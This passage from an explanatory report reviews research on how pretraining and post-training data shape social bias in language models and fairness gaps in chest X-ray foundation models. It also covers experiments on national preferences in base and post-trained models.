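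The standard deviation of scores across the 25 recipes was 1.14 points on StereoSet and 1.77 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 0.84 and 1.21 across the ten seeds. If seeds matter as much for the recipe models as for the smaller Pythia models, chance would explain about half of the variance between recipes. Each recipe had only one seed, so this assumption can't be checked directly.

Some changes to the data had effects that are hard to attribute to chance. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated as most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00%, a drop of about six times the standard deviation between seeds. The same change lowered the StereoSet score by only two points. A different quality filter, which kept the top 10% of documents, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing Reddit from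 Dolma changed the overall score on each test by less than a point.

An auditor can therefore get some idea from the corpus of which stereotypes a model will learn, but would struggle to predict whether a new recipe will raise or lower the overall score. One likely reason is that any large collection of English web text contains most of the same common associations. The 25 models had broadly similar profiles. For instance, all scored at least 67% on disability and below 50% on sexual orientation, although the untrained model's scores suggest that the choice of sentences partly explains this.

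None of the 25 recipes deliberately changed how often a group appears or what words surround it, so they can't show what such a change would do. One obstacle to more targeted experiments is the amount of compute that training takes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reduces it by using very small models whose biases develop much like those of BERT, an older language model from Google. Pretraining one of these small models takes under 30 hours of GPU time instead of more than 500, and the project used them to study the effects of gender imbalance and toxic text. The results of such experiments may depend on the type of model, though. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) deliberately introduced biases into training data and found that the effects varied with model design. Some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately.

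### From the base model to the assistant

The finished assistant's unchanged CrowS-Pairs score suggests that post-training does not change the model's stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues also looked for changes inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They first added noise to the model's internal representation of the word for the group, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. In the post-trained models, values copied from the base model restored the preference almost as well as the post-trained model's own values did, and values copied from the post-trained model worked almost as well as the base model's own values in the base models.

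The strength of the preferences changed somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle stereotypes during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. However, they did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes, so their results support only the narrower conclusion that the post-training these models received did little to remove them.

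Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by experiment. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other model's set, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping and favouring one's own group. Most of the 32 have nothing to do with groups of people; one example is preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

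Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. This is good evidence that a model's starting point affects its biases, but OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in design and size as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining corpus caused the result.

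Testing the base models would not have revealed these biases either. The table shows three of them, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging whether an argument is logical partly by how believable its conclusion is.

| Bias | OLMo: base | OLMo: fine-tuned | T5: base | T5: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
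| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both base models scored close to zero, and fine-tuning moved them in opposite directions on two of the three biases. Itzhak and colleagues suggest this happened because pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that shows only after fine-tuning. If they are right, pretraining can be the main cause of a bias that nobody could have measured at the end of pretraining.

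### Women and men at work

Larger changes appear when models write freely about people. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the link between gender and 220 occupations from the Dolma corpus into an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted gendered words such as "she" and "husband" in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

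They then had the model write about people in each occupation and compared women's share of the output with their share in the corpus. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
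| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average of all 220 | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

For an occupation with 30% women in the corpus, these averages would give about 22% women in the base model's texts and 57% in the finished assistant's. An auditor who relied on word counts from Dolma would have been roughly right about the base model, but would have wrongly predicted a male majority in the assistant's texts.

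The corpus remained more useful for ranking occupations. Thaler and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the base model's texts and moderately with those of the later versions. Mechanics and builders in these texts were still much less likely than scientists to be women.

*Cross-Care* (2024) took a similar approach to links between diseases and demographic groups. Researchers can compare both the corpus and the model with how common a disease actually is in each group, much as they can use labour statistics for occupations.

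The newest evidence comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), which had four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model write stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt did not mention gender, each stage of post-training raised the odds that the character was a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model made half of the characters in an occupation women, those ratios would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76%. If it made 10% of them women, the final figure would be 26%.

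Occupation still affected a character's gender far more than the stage of training did. The odds of a female character were more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of female characters exceeded the share of women in US labour statistics, and the gap grew with each stage.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the supervised fine-tuning data, which has about 2.1 million examples. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, which seems too small a difference to double the odds. When they looked only at mentions of the 15 occupations, most were linked to men, which would predict a change in the opposite direction.

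A change in prompts may also explain part of the jump. A base model can only continue a text, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person story, but instructed the later versions to write one. Thaler and colleagues also used unfinished sentences for the base model and requests for the later versions. In both projects, the first step after pretraining therefore changes both the model and the prompt. The later steps don't have this problem. In the older OLMo model, preference training alone added nearly 17 points to women's average share. In Olmo 3, the differences between the later stages are small compared with their margins of error.

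Post-training also affected stories in which the prompt did state the character's gender. Supervised fine-tuning made the content of stories about men considerably more varied, but that of stories about women only slightly more. After the two later stages, stories about men were still reliably more varied than the base model's, but stories about women were not. Nobody has proposed a count of words in the training data that would have predicted this.

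These shifts are compatible with the stability that Yahia and colleagues found. Suppose that post-training makes a model more likely to write "she" in every occupation. The stereotyped sentence then becomes more probable in a pair about a nurse and less probable in a pair about an engineer. Across a balanced set of pairs, the two changes cancel out and the bias score stays the same, although the assistant now writes about many more women. Bladon and Bent found national preferences in finished models but hardly any in base models, which also suggests that post-training can change how a model treats groups.

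### Do sentence scores forecast behaviour?

A more general objection to tests like CrowS-Pairs is that they compare the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences, while people ask an assistant to write, answer questions or assess other people. A model's score on sentence pairs may not predict what it does in those tasks.

The older evidence supports the objection. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations, such as which words it represents as similar, and bias in its performance on actual tasks. In later experiments on identifying people's occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments, reducing the bias of a pretrained model did little to change its behaviour after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data offered a better opportunity to reduce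 harm. However, these experiments used models fine-tuned for a single narrow task, while a modern assistant does many tasks without further training.

Two tests can also disagree because of a problem with the more realistic one. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one example, a janitor and a scientist discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the question is who failed classes in high school. Unless the text gives more information, the right answer is that it's impossible to tell. The two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that nearly always picks "A" gets a bias score near zero whatever associations it has learned. For these models, the sentence pairs may well be the more informative test.

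Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found a more direct connection between the two kinds of test. They used CrowS-Pairs sentences in English, Chinese, German and Filipino to find the neurons (small units whose values a model computes as it processes text) that contributed most to stereotyped completions in three post-trained models. They then set those neurons to zero and gave the models BBQ questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. The bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma 3 4B, and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo 3 7B. Switching off neurons chosen by a second method had much less effect, so the size of the reduction depends on which neurons are switched off.

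Some of the same mechanisms therefore influence both sentence preferences and answers to questions, which makes it less likely that the sentence tests measure something irrelevant. But to use these tests for forecasting, an auditor would need to know that models with higher CrowS-Pairs scores also give more stereotyped answers, which Gamboa and colleagues did not test. The reductions of 85%, 22% and 26% also show that the connection is much stronger in some models than in others.

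Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reports that every model it evaluated produced harmful stereotypes in free text, including associations that the same model classified as harmful when asked. The stereotypes also varied with the language of the prompt and tended to target groups that are prominent where people speak that language. An audit of an English corpus, checked against an English test, could miss stereotypes that appear only in other languages.

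## Chest X-ray models: when the balance of patients matters

A hospital that adapts a foundation model to read its X-rays can choose which patients' images to train it on. The usual advice is to include plenty of images from every group, because more data from a group should make the model more accurate for that group. Medical images are useful for testing this because some collections record each patient's age, sex and race, and how staff took the image. Researchers can keep the number of training images fixed and change only whose images they are.

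Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned the expectation into a formula. A group's allocation is the fraction of a fixed training set that comes from it. If a group supplies m of the n training examples, then

error for the group = σ² / m^p + τ² / n^q + δ.

The first term shrinks as the group's own examples increase, and the second shrinks as the total number of examples increases, whichever group they come from. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. These constants can all differ between groups. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ is zero and only the total matters. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero.

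One of their tests used photographs of skin lesions, which a model had to classify as malignant or benign. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, and the error is 1 minus the AUROC. Suppose a developer has 4,000 images, half from patients under 55 and half from older patients. With the fitted constants, the formula gives an error of 0.081 for the older patients and 0.056 for the younger ones. Replacing half of the older patients' images with images of younger patients raises the older group's error by 15%. The opposite change raises the younger group's error by only 4%, because images of older patients also improve the model's accuracy on younger ones.

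The formula also implies that a small group should often make up a larger share of the training images than of the patient population, even if the developer cares only about average accuracy. If the constants are the same for every group and p is 1, a group that makes up 10% of patients should supply 25% of the images.

Using the formula to plan a dataset is harder. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and calculated how to divide 40,000 new reviews between two genres so that the model would do as well as possible on whichever genre it handled worse. When they repeated this with ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Adding data can also make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. When they removed one source of 7,401 skin images, all of them benign, the AUROC on images from the other sources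 rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Moving a group from 0% to 100%

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, by researchers at Oxford and Imperial College London, tested the expectation on many more groups. The team trained models for three tasks: detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions, and recognizing toxic online comments. They then fine-tuned each model on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained nine models for each share and repeated the procedure for different ways of dividing the data into two groups.

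The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy as its allocation rose. The table gives the change along that line as allocation goes from 0% to 100%, in percentage points, averaged over the two groups. The last column is for models in which the team trained only the final layer.

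| Data | Groups | Whole model fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Side or frontal view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Aged under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin images | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin images | Women or men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
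| Skin images | Aged under or over 50 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Race mentioned or not | 3.7 | 0.4 |

When the team divided the data at random, the change was 0.0 points for X-rays, −1.0 for skin images and 0.8 for comments, so differences of about a point in the last two datasets may be noise.

A chest X-ray model fine-tuned only on men was almost as accurate for women as one fine-tuned only on women. The sex of the patients clearly mattered for skin images, but based on the fitted line, going from 30% women to 50% would improve accuracy for women by only about 1.2 points. The models' loss changed about twice as steeply near 0% and 100% women as overall, so leaving a group out does more harm than a moderate imbalance. The speech recognizers trained only on men or only on women showed the same pattern.

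The team also tried the formula from 2021 but could not fit it reliably, probably because the model's performance on some groups did not improve at all with more data. For X-rays of women, one constant was estimated at 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746.

They then checked three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others. The group may have been rare in the data the model first learned from, or the model may have initially performed poorly on it. Positive cases may also be unusually common or rare in the group, so that changing its allocation also changes the mix of positive and negative cases.

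A group's share of the earlier training data did not significantly predict how much it benefited from a larger allocation in any of the three datasets. Across the 22 groups of X-rays, the correlation was 0.06. Patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up only about a fifth of the earlier data, yet their results did not improve as their allocation rose. For comments, the correlation was 0.59 in the expected direction and narrowly missed significance with only 12 groups, so rarity may matter there. Initial accuracy was a better predictor for X-rays (0.52) and comments (0.93), but did not predict benefit for skin images. The mix of positive and negative cases predicted benefit only for comments. None of the three measures is dependable across tasks, but the earlier training data was small, with at most 33,237 examples, and came from the same collections.

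### Groups that the model keeps apart

The team's explanation, which it calls the latent separation hypothesis, is that the balance of groups in the training data matters to the extent that a model's internal representations separate those groups. The chest X-ray model turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer makes the diagnosis from those numbers alone. If X-rays of women and men with the same diagnosis produce similar numbers, whatever the last layer learns from men will also work for women. But if frontal and side views produce very different numbers, the last layer needs examples of both.

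To measure separation, they used the total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event S:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose one of the model's numbers is low in 50% of women's X-rays with effusion, medium in 30% and high in 20%. For men's X-rays with effusion, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The largest difference is 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1.

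The team proved a theorem for models in which the representations stay fixed and only the last layer changes. Take two such models, fine-tuned on datasets that differ only in their allocations. Let Acc₁ and Acc₂ be their overall balanced accuracies, and Acc₁(g) and Acc₂(g) their accuracies for group g. If the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε among cases with the same correct answer, then

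|Acc₁(g) − Acc₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|.

Changing the allocation can alter a group's accuracy by at most twice the separation, plus any change in overall accuracy. Because the groups' representations differ by at most ε, each model's accuracy for group g is within ε of its own overall accuracy. Adding these two differences to the difference between the models' overall accuracies, |Acc₁ − Acc₂|, gives the bound.

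This guarantee is too loose to be much use in practice. With a separation of 0.05, a group's accuracy could still change by 10 points while overall accuracy stays the same. When only the last layer was trained, the largest change in the table for chest X-rays was 1.4 points. Ruling out a change of more than one point would require a separation of 0.005 or less. The theorem also covers only half of the hypothesis, because it doesn't imply that well-separated groups will respond strongly to their allocation.

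Estimating ε is difficult too. The theorem uses the distance between the full lists of numbers, but the team measured the distance for each number separately and averaged the results, which can give a much smaller value. Small samples bias the estimates upwards. In the skin images, even randomly chosen groups had a measured separation above 0.25.

The practical case for the hypothesis therefore rests on the experiments. In the simplest one, a model had to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as odd or even. The separation between digits below 5 and the rest was 0.17, about twice that between the colours. Accuracy on a range of digits dropped sharply as their allocation fell, while changing the allocation of colours made almost no difference. The groups had equal shares of the earlier data, equal initial accuracy and equal proportions of odd digits, so none of the three common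 explanations could account for this.

In the three real datasets, groups with greater separation also responded more to their allocation. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 for models that were fully fine-tuned or trained from scratch, so separation accounted for 11% to 86% of the variation in response. Each dataset had only 5 to 11 divisions, so one unusual division could change these figures a lot.

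To test whether separation is a cause, the team trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty for keeping groups apart. The average effect of allocation fell from 1.0 point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty reduced separation only from 0.995 to 0.87, and the theorem rules out nothing at either level. The result is only suggestive, because a model this much less accurate may respond less to its fine-tuning data for reasons other than reduced separation.

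### Balancing patients or balancing views

The test closest to what a hospital might do used two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO, each trained on more than a million images. The team added a single classification layer to each model and trained that layer on 16,000 chest X-rays, again varying the allocations. Both models separated the images most by view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. If the hypothesis is right, balancing views and scanner types should help most.

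Separation predicted the effect of allocation, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing by view or scanner raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 points in both models, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. When CheXagent was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights throughout the model, the correlation was 0.78, and balancing the views again gained about 3 points compared with leaving one view out. A hospital that already has a fair number of both views would gain less.

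An auditor of this kind of fine-tuning would learn more from counting X-ray views than from counting women and men. But all the tasks had only two possible answers, and the groups were coarse, so the balance of more specific ethnic groups might matter even if the balance of white and non-white patients does not. The team also kept dataset size fixed, so they did not test what happens when a developer adds images of one group without removing any of another.

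When the team trained models from scratch, a group's loss changed about ten times as steeply with its allocation as when they trained only the last layer. This is the main reason not to extend the finding to pretraining. Fine-tuning has modest effects partly because the model has already learned from both groups, so the makeup of the original training data could matter a great deal even if the balance of the fine-tuning data hardly does.

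### Gaps between groups of patients

A model can be insensitive to the balance of its fine-tuning data and still be less accurate for some patients than for others. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined a proprietary model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They could not change the model, so they trained three classifiers on its output for labelled X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. For comparison, they trained all the layers of an ordinary neural network on the same X-rays. About 59% of these images showed men, and 78% showed White patients, 15% Asian and 7% Black.

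Black patients in the collection were eight years younger than White patients on average, and fewer of their X-rays showed pleural effusion. A simple comparison might therefore have mixed up the effects of race with those of age or illness, so the team resampled the test images to even out these differences. They set each model's threshold for a positive result so that 20% of negative cases overall would be false alarms, then scored each group by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its detection rate. The foundation model's score for recognizing X-rays without abnormalities was 6.8–7.8% lower for women than the average across groups, and its score for detecting pleural effusion was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients. The ordinary network had smaller gaps.

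Both approaches used the same labelled X-rays, so the balance of patients in those images can't explain why the foundation model had larger gaps. Glocker and colleagues think the more than 700,000 images from India in its pretraining data may have contributed to the racial gap, but they knew too little about the data to check. They also could not fine-tune the foundation model's inner layers, which may explain some of the difference.

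The patient counts also would not have shown which groups would get poor results on which tasks. Black patients were the smallest group in CheXpert, but the simplest classifier built on the foundation model recognized X-rays without abnormalities slightly better for them (AUROC 0.87) than for White or Asian patients (0.85 each).

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, fully fine-tuned six foundation models on the same collection of X-rays. Three had been pretrained on ordinary photographs and three on chest X-rays. Averaged over 14 labels, all six were less accurate for women than for men. But all six detected pleural effusion better in women, although it was about equally common in both sexes and most of the X-rays were of men.

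The source of the pretraining images also affected the gaps. The table shows results for the combined predictions of each set of three models. A gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group AUROC, with AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Pretraining images | AUROC | Gap between sexes | Gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Chest X-rays | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |

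The models pretrained on photographs, which were not trained on X-rays until fine-tuning, had the smaller gaps. The models pretrained on X-rays did relatively well for White and Asian patients, while those pretrained on photographs did relatively well for Black patients. That is what one would expect if the makeup of the X-ray collections had an effect. But pretraining on more X-rays also helped. When Khan and colleagues pretrained one type of model on two collections instead of the smaller one alone, the gap between sexes fell from 1.58 to 1.29 and the gap between races from 3.09 to 2.82.

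Khan and colleagues then cut the fine-tuning data so that each racial group had as many X-rays as the smallest group, about 5,600. This improved racial fairness relative to a model trained from scratch, but most models pretrained on X-rays remained less fair than those pretrained on photographs. They attribute the remaining gaps mainly to pretraining. The differences between the models partly support this, but features of the images and labels shared by all six models could also produce a gap. Similarly, balancing the captioned pictures used to train CLIP models left most of their largest gender associations in place.

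More recent evidence is also mixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models performed better for men in three collections, with smaller gaps in the two where the numbers of women and men were closer. The closer balance may explain the smaller gaps, but the collections come from different hospitals and differ in other ways. Differences by age are harder to explain by patient numbers. In CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64, 0.75 for older patients and 0.60 for those under 40. The average age in that collection is about 63, so older patients are not rare.

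*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared classifiers built on the output of several foundation models and trained on men only, women only or everyone. Most models showed some bias, but DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, showed no significant gaps, though it also had the lowest median score. The effect of training on the same patients therefore depends on the foundation model.

### Gaps that balance cannot close

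The formula from 2021 shows how a gap can remain even when the groups are perfectly balanced. Suppose, in an invented example, that the error for each of two groups is 1/√m + δ, where m is the number of images from the group and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. For group A, δ is 5%, and for group B it is 10%.

| Images from A | Images from B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
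| 9,000 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 13.2% | 7.1 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 5.0 points |
| 276 | 9,724 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0 points |

Balancing the data helps group B but leaves 70% of the gap between the groups. To close the rest by changing each group's share of the data, the developer would have to discard nearly all of group A's images, which would almost double group A's error.

Labels are one reason δ might differ. In large X-ray collections, a program usually extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) follows earlier work in treating every finding that isn't clearly positive as negative, including uncertain ones. If radiologists write "possible effusion" more often for one group, more of that group's real effusions will be labeled negative. Adding images from that group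 would add more of the same errors. The test labels would contain these errors too, so the measured gap could also be wrong.

The way hospitals take images can have a similar effect. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and all six did worse when the image showed no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the models were probably using the drain to identify some cases. If one group's X-rays more often come from before treatment, the models will miss more cases in that group. Adding more images of untreated collapsed lungs might solve this, but including equal numbers of patients from each group won't if most of the positive examples in every group show drains.

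The type of scanner can cause errors in the same way. In the chest X-rays used for the allocation experiments, 35% of images from portable scanners showed effusion, compared with 11% from fixed scanners. A model that treats signs of a portable scanner as evidence of illness will produce more false positives in any group whose healthy members often have portable X-rays.

Some images are also harder to read. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) lists image complexity and inconsistent labelling among the reasons bias can remain in balanced datasets. Rolf and colleagues warn that calculating the best allocation of data might lead people to collect more from a small group when that group needs a better model.

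Other gaps arise only when a hospital turns a model's scores into decisions. Suppose a model flags every X-ray with a score above 50. In one group, healthy patients typically score 30 and sick ones 60, and in another, healthy patients score 40 and sick ones 70. The model distinguishes sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, but it flags a larger share of the second group, including more of its healthy patients. A separate threshold for each group would correct this without any new training data.

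*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public foundation models. Within a hospital, racial groups differed significantly in false-alarm rates at a shared threshold, but no model had a significant racial difference in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In most models, a lower false-alarm rate for a racial group came with a lower detection rate, as in the example. Women and men differed in false-alarm rates in four of five datasets and in AUROC in one. The results were the same for 299 other models, whose pretraining varied in method and data and in one case was skipped, so changing the pretraining data did not create or remove the pattern.

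The results from Glocker and colleagues partly fit this account. For X-rays without abnormalities, the AUROC was 0.02 lower for women in all four of their models. The detection rate at the shared threshold was 4 points lower for women in the ordinary network and 6 to 9 points lower in the classifiers built on the foundation model. But thresholds can't explain the racial gaps of about 3 points that Khan and colleagues found in AUROC. The 2026 results may also show no significant difference partly because some groups had few patients.

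Developers often lack the information they need to balance patients or set separate thresholds. Queiroz and colleagues surveyed datasets containing about 74 million medical images. The three largest datasets supply about 90% of those images, and none of them includes patients' sex or race.

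## Countries and opinions: preferences that appear after pretraining

People ask language models about wars, trade disputes and elections, so it matters whether a model tends to favor one country. In experiments by Bladon and Bent, most models showed clear preferences between countries only after post-training, whereas stereotypes about people come largely from pretraining.

### Seven pairs of models

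Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says it was a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate.

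The researchers used 79 accounts, on subjects from espionage to humanitarian crises, and filled the blanks with every pairing of eight countries. They took steps to avoid mistaking other habits for a preference. The first-named country was the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others. Every pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever answer comes first. The researchers also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China as the more justified country and its opponent as the less justified one. The main analysis uses the 31 accounts in which models usually switched their answer between the two questions.

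Instead of counting answers, Bladon and Bent recorded the probability the model gave to each one and calculated the log-odds:

score = log P(China) − log P(other country).

A score of 0 means no preference. Because the score is a natural logarithm, a score of 1 means the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose China as the other country, and −1 means the reverse. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 whatever the starting score, so shifts are easy to compare between models.

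The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from log-odds of −0.15 in the base model to +2.91 after post-training. China's probability rose from 46% to 95%. The odds went from slightly below even to about 18 to 1, an increase by a factor of e^3.06, or about 21. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 is the final odds, not the increase.

The table gives the results for English prompts. The shifts for Llama and Gemma are approximate.

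| Model | Maker | Score after post-training | Odds | Shift from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China | +3.06 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China | +0.42 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against | +1.36 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.72 | 2.1 to 1 against | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, US | −0.96 | 2.6 to 1 against | −0.75 |
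| Gemma 4 | Google, US | −1.01 | 2.7 to 1 against | −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral, France | −2.77 | 16 to 1 against | −2.04 |

Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral, with scores between −0.73 and −0.15. "Near neutral" is a little generous for the lowest of these, since −0.73 means odds of 2 to 1 against China. The seventh, GLM's base model, scored −1.47.

### Does the maker's country explain the shifts?

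Six of the seven models shifted in what Bladon and Bent call the maker's direction, which is towards China for Chinese companies' models and away from it for Western companies' models. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur in 16 of the 128 possible outcomes (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen and Mistral account for nearly two-thirds of the net shift.

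The count of six is also fragile. Yi often opens its answer with a bracket, so the researchers supplied the bracket before measuring the probabilities of the two answers. Without this step, Yi would have appeared to move towards China, making the count seven out of seven (p = 0.016). GLM's base model may not be a true base model, because it may already have learned from instructions. Leaving GLM out gives five out of six (p = 0.22). Mistral rarely answered in the required form. Its base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, and its post-trained version gave them 9% in English, so its scores describe a small and possibly unrepresentative part of what it might have written.

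Moving away from China also does not mean that a model favours its developer's own country. In English, the post-trained model from Mistral, a French company, scored France at −1.46. The three Western models were least unfavourable to China when its opponent was the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies taught their models to side with America.

A simpler explanation, that post-training exaggerates existing leanings, fits four of the seven models. Post-training tends to make answers more decided, and every base model leaned at least slightly against China. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Yi all moved further against China, as this explanation predicts. Qwen, Baichuan and GLM need a different one, but GLM has the doubtful base model and Baichuan's final score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The case that models acquire their makers' national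 preferences therefore depends heavily on Qwen.

Qwen's preference is real, but its size varies a lot with how researchers ask. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its odds on who had acted more justifiably fell from 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. When they had it write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its overall odds were 2.3 to 1. Asking for reasoning first also moved Gemma from 2.7 to 1 against China to about 100 to 1 against, and GLM from nearly even to 12 to 1 against. The direction of a preference was much more stable than its size, and it stayed the same in six of the seven models.

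The researchers also tested the models on invented countries. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest of eight and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Qwen therefore seems to have learned a broad association that doesn't depend on facts about China.

The language of the prompt mattered too. In French, Mistral's score for France rose from −1.46 to +0.45, although Mistral was also far more likely to answer in the required form. In Chinese, five of the seven post-trained models became more favourable to China and two became less so, which could easily be chance. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. Bladon and Bent use these shifts only as a baseline, but a sign test gives p = 0.016 for seven shifts out of seven in the same direction. The effect is small, and the translations,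 produced by another language model, may have contributed to it. Still, it suggests that pretraining leaves some preferences that depend on language.

Base models may also have preferences that this test doesn't bring out, as Itzhak and colleagues suggested for cognitive biases. To find out whether pretraining contributed to a preference, researchers need to give the same post-training to models with different pretraining.

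### Political text in pretraining

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a small-scale experiment with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned from relatively little Chinese text. They continued pretraining copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained news articles scripted by the Chinese government. The second contained other state-controlled news, matched to the first by topic and date, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web text. All the resulting models then received standard post-training in English.

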